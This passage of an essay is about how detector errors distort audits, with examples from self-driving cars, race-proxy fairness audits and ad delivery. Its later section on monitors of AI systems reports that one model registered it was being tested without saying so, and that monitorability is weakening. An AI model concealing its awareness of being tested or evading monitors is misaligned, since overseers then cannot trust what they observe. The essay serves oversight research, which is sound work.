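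Social scientists face a version of the same problem. TeBlunthuis and colleagues point out that moderators of online forums use the toxicity classifier Perspective, and Wikipedia moderators use a similar tool called ORES. A researcher who studies moderation with the same tool the moderators use is measuring behaviour that the tool's errors have already shaped.

Having people check a small sample avoids the assumption of independence. About 40 of 200 randomly chosen frames contain a pedestrian, which gives the compliance rate a standard error of about 5 points. That is enough to rule out 65%. The sample also has a 98% chance of including at least one missed pedestrian, which would rule out 100%. The sample must be random, because if people check only the frames that the auditor's detector marks as violations, they will find no violations when the detectors are identical. They also need a view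 of the street that doesn't depend on the same camera, since glare that hides a pedestrian from the detector may also hide the pedestrian from them.

### Differences between groups and settings

Unequal error rates can make violations appear more common in one condition than another when they aren't. Suppose 5% of daytime episodes and 5% of night episodes contain a violation. The detector's sensitivity is 0.9 at both times, but its specificity is 0.95 by day and 0.85 at night. It flags 9% of the daytime episodes and 19% of the night ones, so the car appears to commit violations about twice as often at night. Unequal error rates can also hide a real difference. If the true rates are 10% by day and 4% at night, and the specificities are 0.95 and 0.90 with sensitivity still 0.9, the detector flags 13.5% of daytime episodes and 13.2% of night ones.

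Correcting both settings with one pooled specificity makes the false difference larger. If the auditor uses 0.90 for both day and night in the first example, the formula divides the 9.5-point gap by 0.8, giving 11.9 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies the corresponding assumption for language-model judges. Developers can reuse a judge's measured error rates across models only if the judge errs equally often on each model's answers.

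Errors in the group labels cause a different problem. Outside mortgage lending, American lenders generally may not ask borrowers their race, so regulators have inferred it from names and addresses. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested this approach on 1.85 million registered voters in North Carolina who had reported their own race. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group and gender in the same postal area. They measured the gap in monthly premiums between Black and White voters, once using reported race and once using inferred race.

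With reported race, the gap between average Black and White premiums was $2.66. Mislabelling alone would shrink it to $1.71, a figure found by replacing each person's premium with the average for their true group and comparing these averages across the inferred groups. Of the people labelled Black, 22% had reported being White, so this group's average was only $2.08 above the true White average. Of the people labelled White, 11% had reported being Black and 3% belonged to other groups, so this group's average was $0.37 above the true White average.

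The audit with actual premiums and inferred race, however, gave a gap of $3.42. In these data, both premiums and inferred race depend on where people live. A White voter is more likely to be labelled Black in an area with many Black residents, where premiums also tend to be higher. The red-light detector has the same flaw, since its false alarms occur where the driver would brake anyway. After controlling for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with inferred race ($2.27) than with reported race ($1.74). For Asian and Hispanic voters, the same controls brought the two results within six cents of each other.

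An auditor relying on the study's accuracy figures would have had no warning. The study reports 73.9% accuracy for Black voters, but that is the share of "Black" labels that were correct (the positive predictive value, or PPV). Only 65% of Black voters were labeled "Black" (the sensitivity).

In online advertising, the error can work in the opposite direction. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) considers auditors who show two ads to the same audience at the same time and compare the share of Black users among the people each ad reaches. The paper proves that errors in inferred race always make the platform's bias look smaller if the platform's algorithm responds to true race. In its sample, also of North Carolina voters, 47% of the people labelled Black were White and 14% of those labelled White were Black. If one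 ad reaches 8.7% of Black users and 11.3% of White users, and the other reaches 10% of both, the true difference in the Black share is 6.5 percentage points. With these error rates, the auditor would measure a difference of about 2 points.

Imana and colleagues correct for this by working backwards from platforms' published totals and the error rates. In their simulations, the corrected test detected biases that the uncorrected one missed. Some of this gain is probably illusory, because the correction magnifies random variation along with the bias, and the test treats the corrected counts as direct observations. Imana and colleagues warn that auditors must measure the error rates on the audience they are auditing.

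The two results differ because the outcome depends on different things in each. Mislabelling hides a difference when the outcome depends only on people's true group, but it can exaggerate one when the outcome depends on something that also influences the label, such as an address. An auditor who has only inferred labels usually can't tell which case applies. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that the size of a disparity generally can't be determined from such labels, and *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) finds that the estimate also depends on the probability threshold the auditor uses to assign people to groups. An auditor checking whether a car brakes equally often for children and adults would have the same difficulty if they relied on a detector to identify the children.

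### Inferring intentions from weights

If a head gives pedestrians no weight, an overseer might conclude that nobody who built the car cared about them. How strongly the missing weight supports this depends on the head a careful designer would have obtained with the same detector. On the road with 1% prevalence, the best policy under the earlier penalties never brakes. A designer who ignores collisions gets the same policy, so a missing weight is no evidence either way. On the road with 20% prevalence, the careful designer's policy brakes after every "present" report, so a missing weight would be strong evidence of carelessness.

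Small weights are ambiguous too, because detector errors shrink them by a factor that depends on prevalence. The penalties the designers chose for training are better evidence of their intentions. An overseer can also refit the head to human-checked concepts. If the refitted head still gives pedestrians almost no weight, detector errors can't be the reason. For a policy that learned by trial and error, the overseer should examine the reward, especially whether it was calculated from true collisions or from the detector's output.

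The designers of the car that never brakes are still responsible for choosing to put it on the road with a detector so poor that ignoring it was the best policy. An overseer may learn more about their priorities from that choice than from any weight in the head.

### Monitors that read internal activity

Most advanced AI systems have no readable head, so overseers rely on monitors instead. The monitor is often another AI model that reviews the system's actions and written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its tests indicate several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar concern at the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing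 its reasoning down. Anthropic is therefore putting more effort into monitors that read a model's internal activity directly.

These monitors are also concept detectors, for concepts such as "the model is hiding something". Anthropic already uses some in production, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

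One such tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), trains one model to describe a language model's internal activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes registered that it was being tested without mentioning this in its output. But the training rewards accurate rebuilding whether or not the description is true, so a description could carry information that its words don't express, much like a leaky concept score. Both translating models also start as copies of the model under audit, so they might share its errors. The right response to both problems is to check findings with independent methods, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in their audit.

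To estimate the rate of misbehaviour from such a monitor's flags, an overseer would need to know the monitor's sensitivity and specificity. Measuring these requires cases in which someone knows what the model was doing. Researchers can create such cases by deliberately training a model to misbehave, as in one of the benchmarks that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used. But a monitor that catches 90% of this planted misbehaviour may catch less of the misbehaviour that arises without deliberate training.

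### What an audit report should state

An audit report should give the detector's error rates as counts for each setting or group it compares. From "45 of 50 pedestrians detected at night", readers can calculate that the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%, which they couldn't do from "90%" alone. The report should also state how the auditors chose the human-checked cases and whether any were used to train the detector.

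The auditor's report should then state whether the auditor's detector and the policy's share a camera, training images or an underlying model, and how many human-checked cases both got wrong. In a random sample of 200 frames, the policy's detector misses only about four pedestrians. Four misses are too few to show whether the auditor's detector repeats 10% or 20% of the policy detector's misses, so a report based on such a sample should present the errors' independence as an assumption.

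Auditors should report each finding with and without correction, along with the error rate at which it would change. For the episodes with a flagged rate of 12%, they should state that the corrected rate is 2.5% and would be zero if the specificity were 0.88. If a correction produces a negative count or a compliance rate above 100%, they should report that as evidence against the correction's assumptions instead of rounding to the nearest possible value. When they quote the policy's reasons, they should state whether anyone checked them against the actual street scene or only against the policy's computation.

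Some findings need rewording more than correction. An auditor with only the policy's own detector could accurately write, "The car braked in all 260 frames in which its detector reported a pedestrian. We did not measure how often it brakes for pedestrians."
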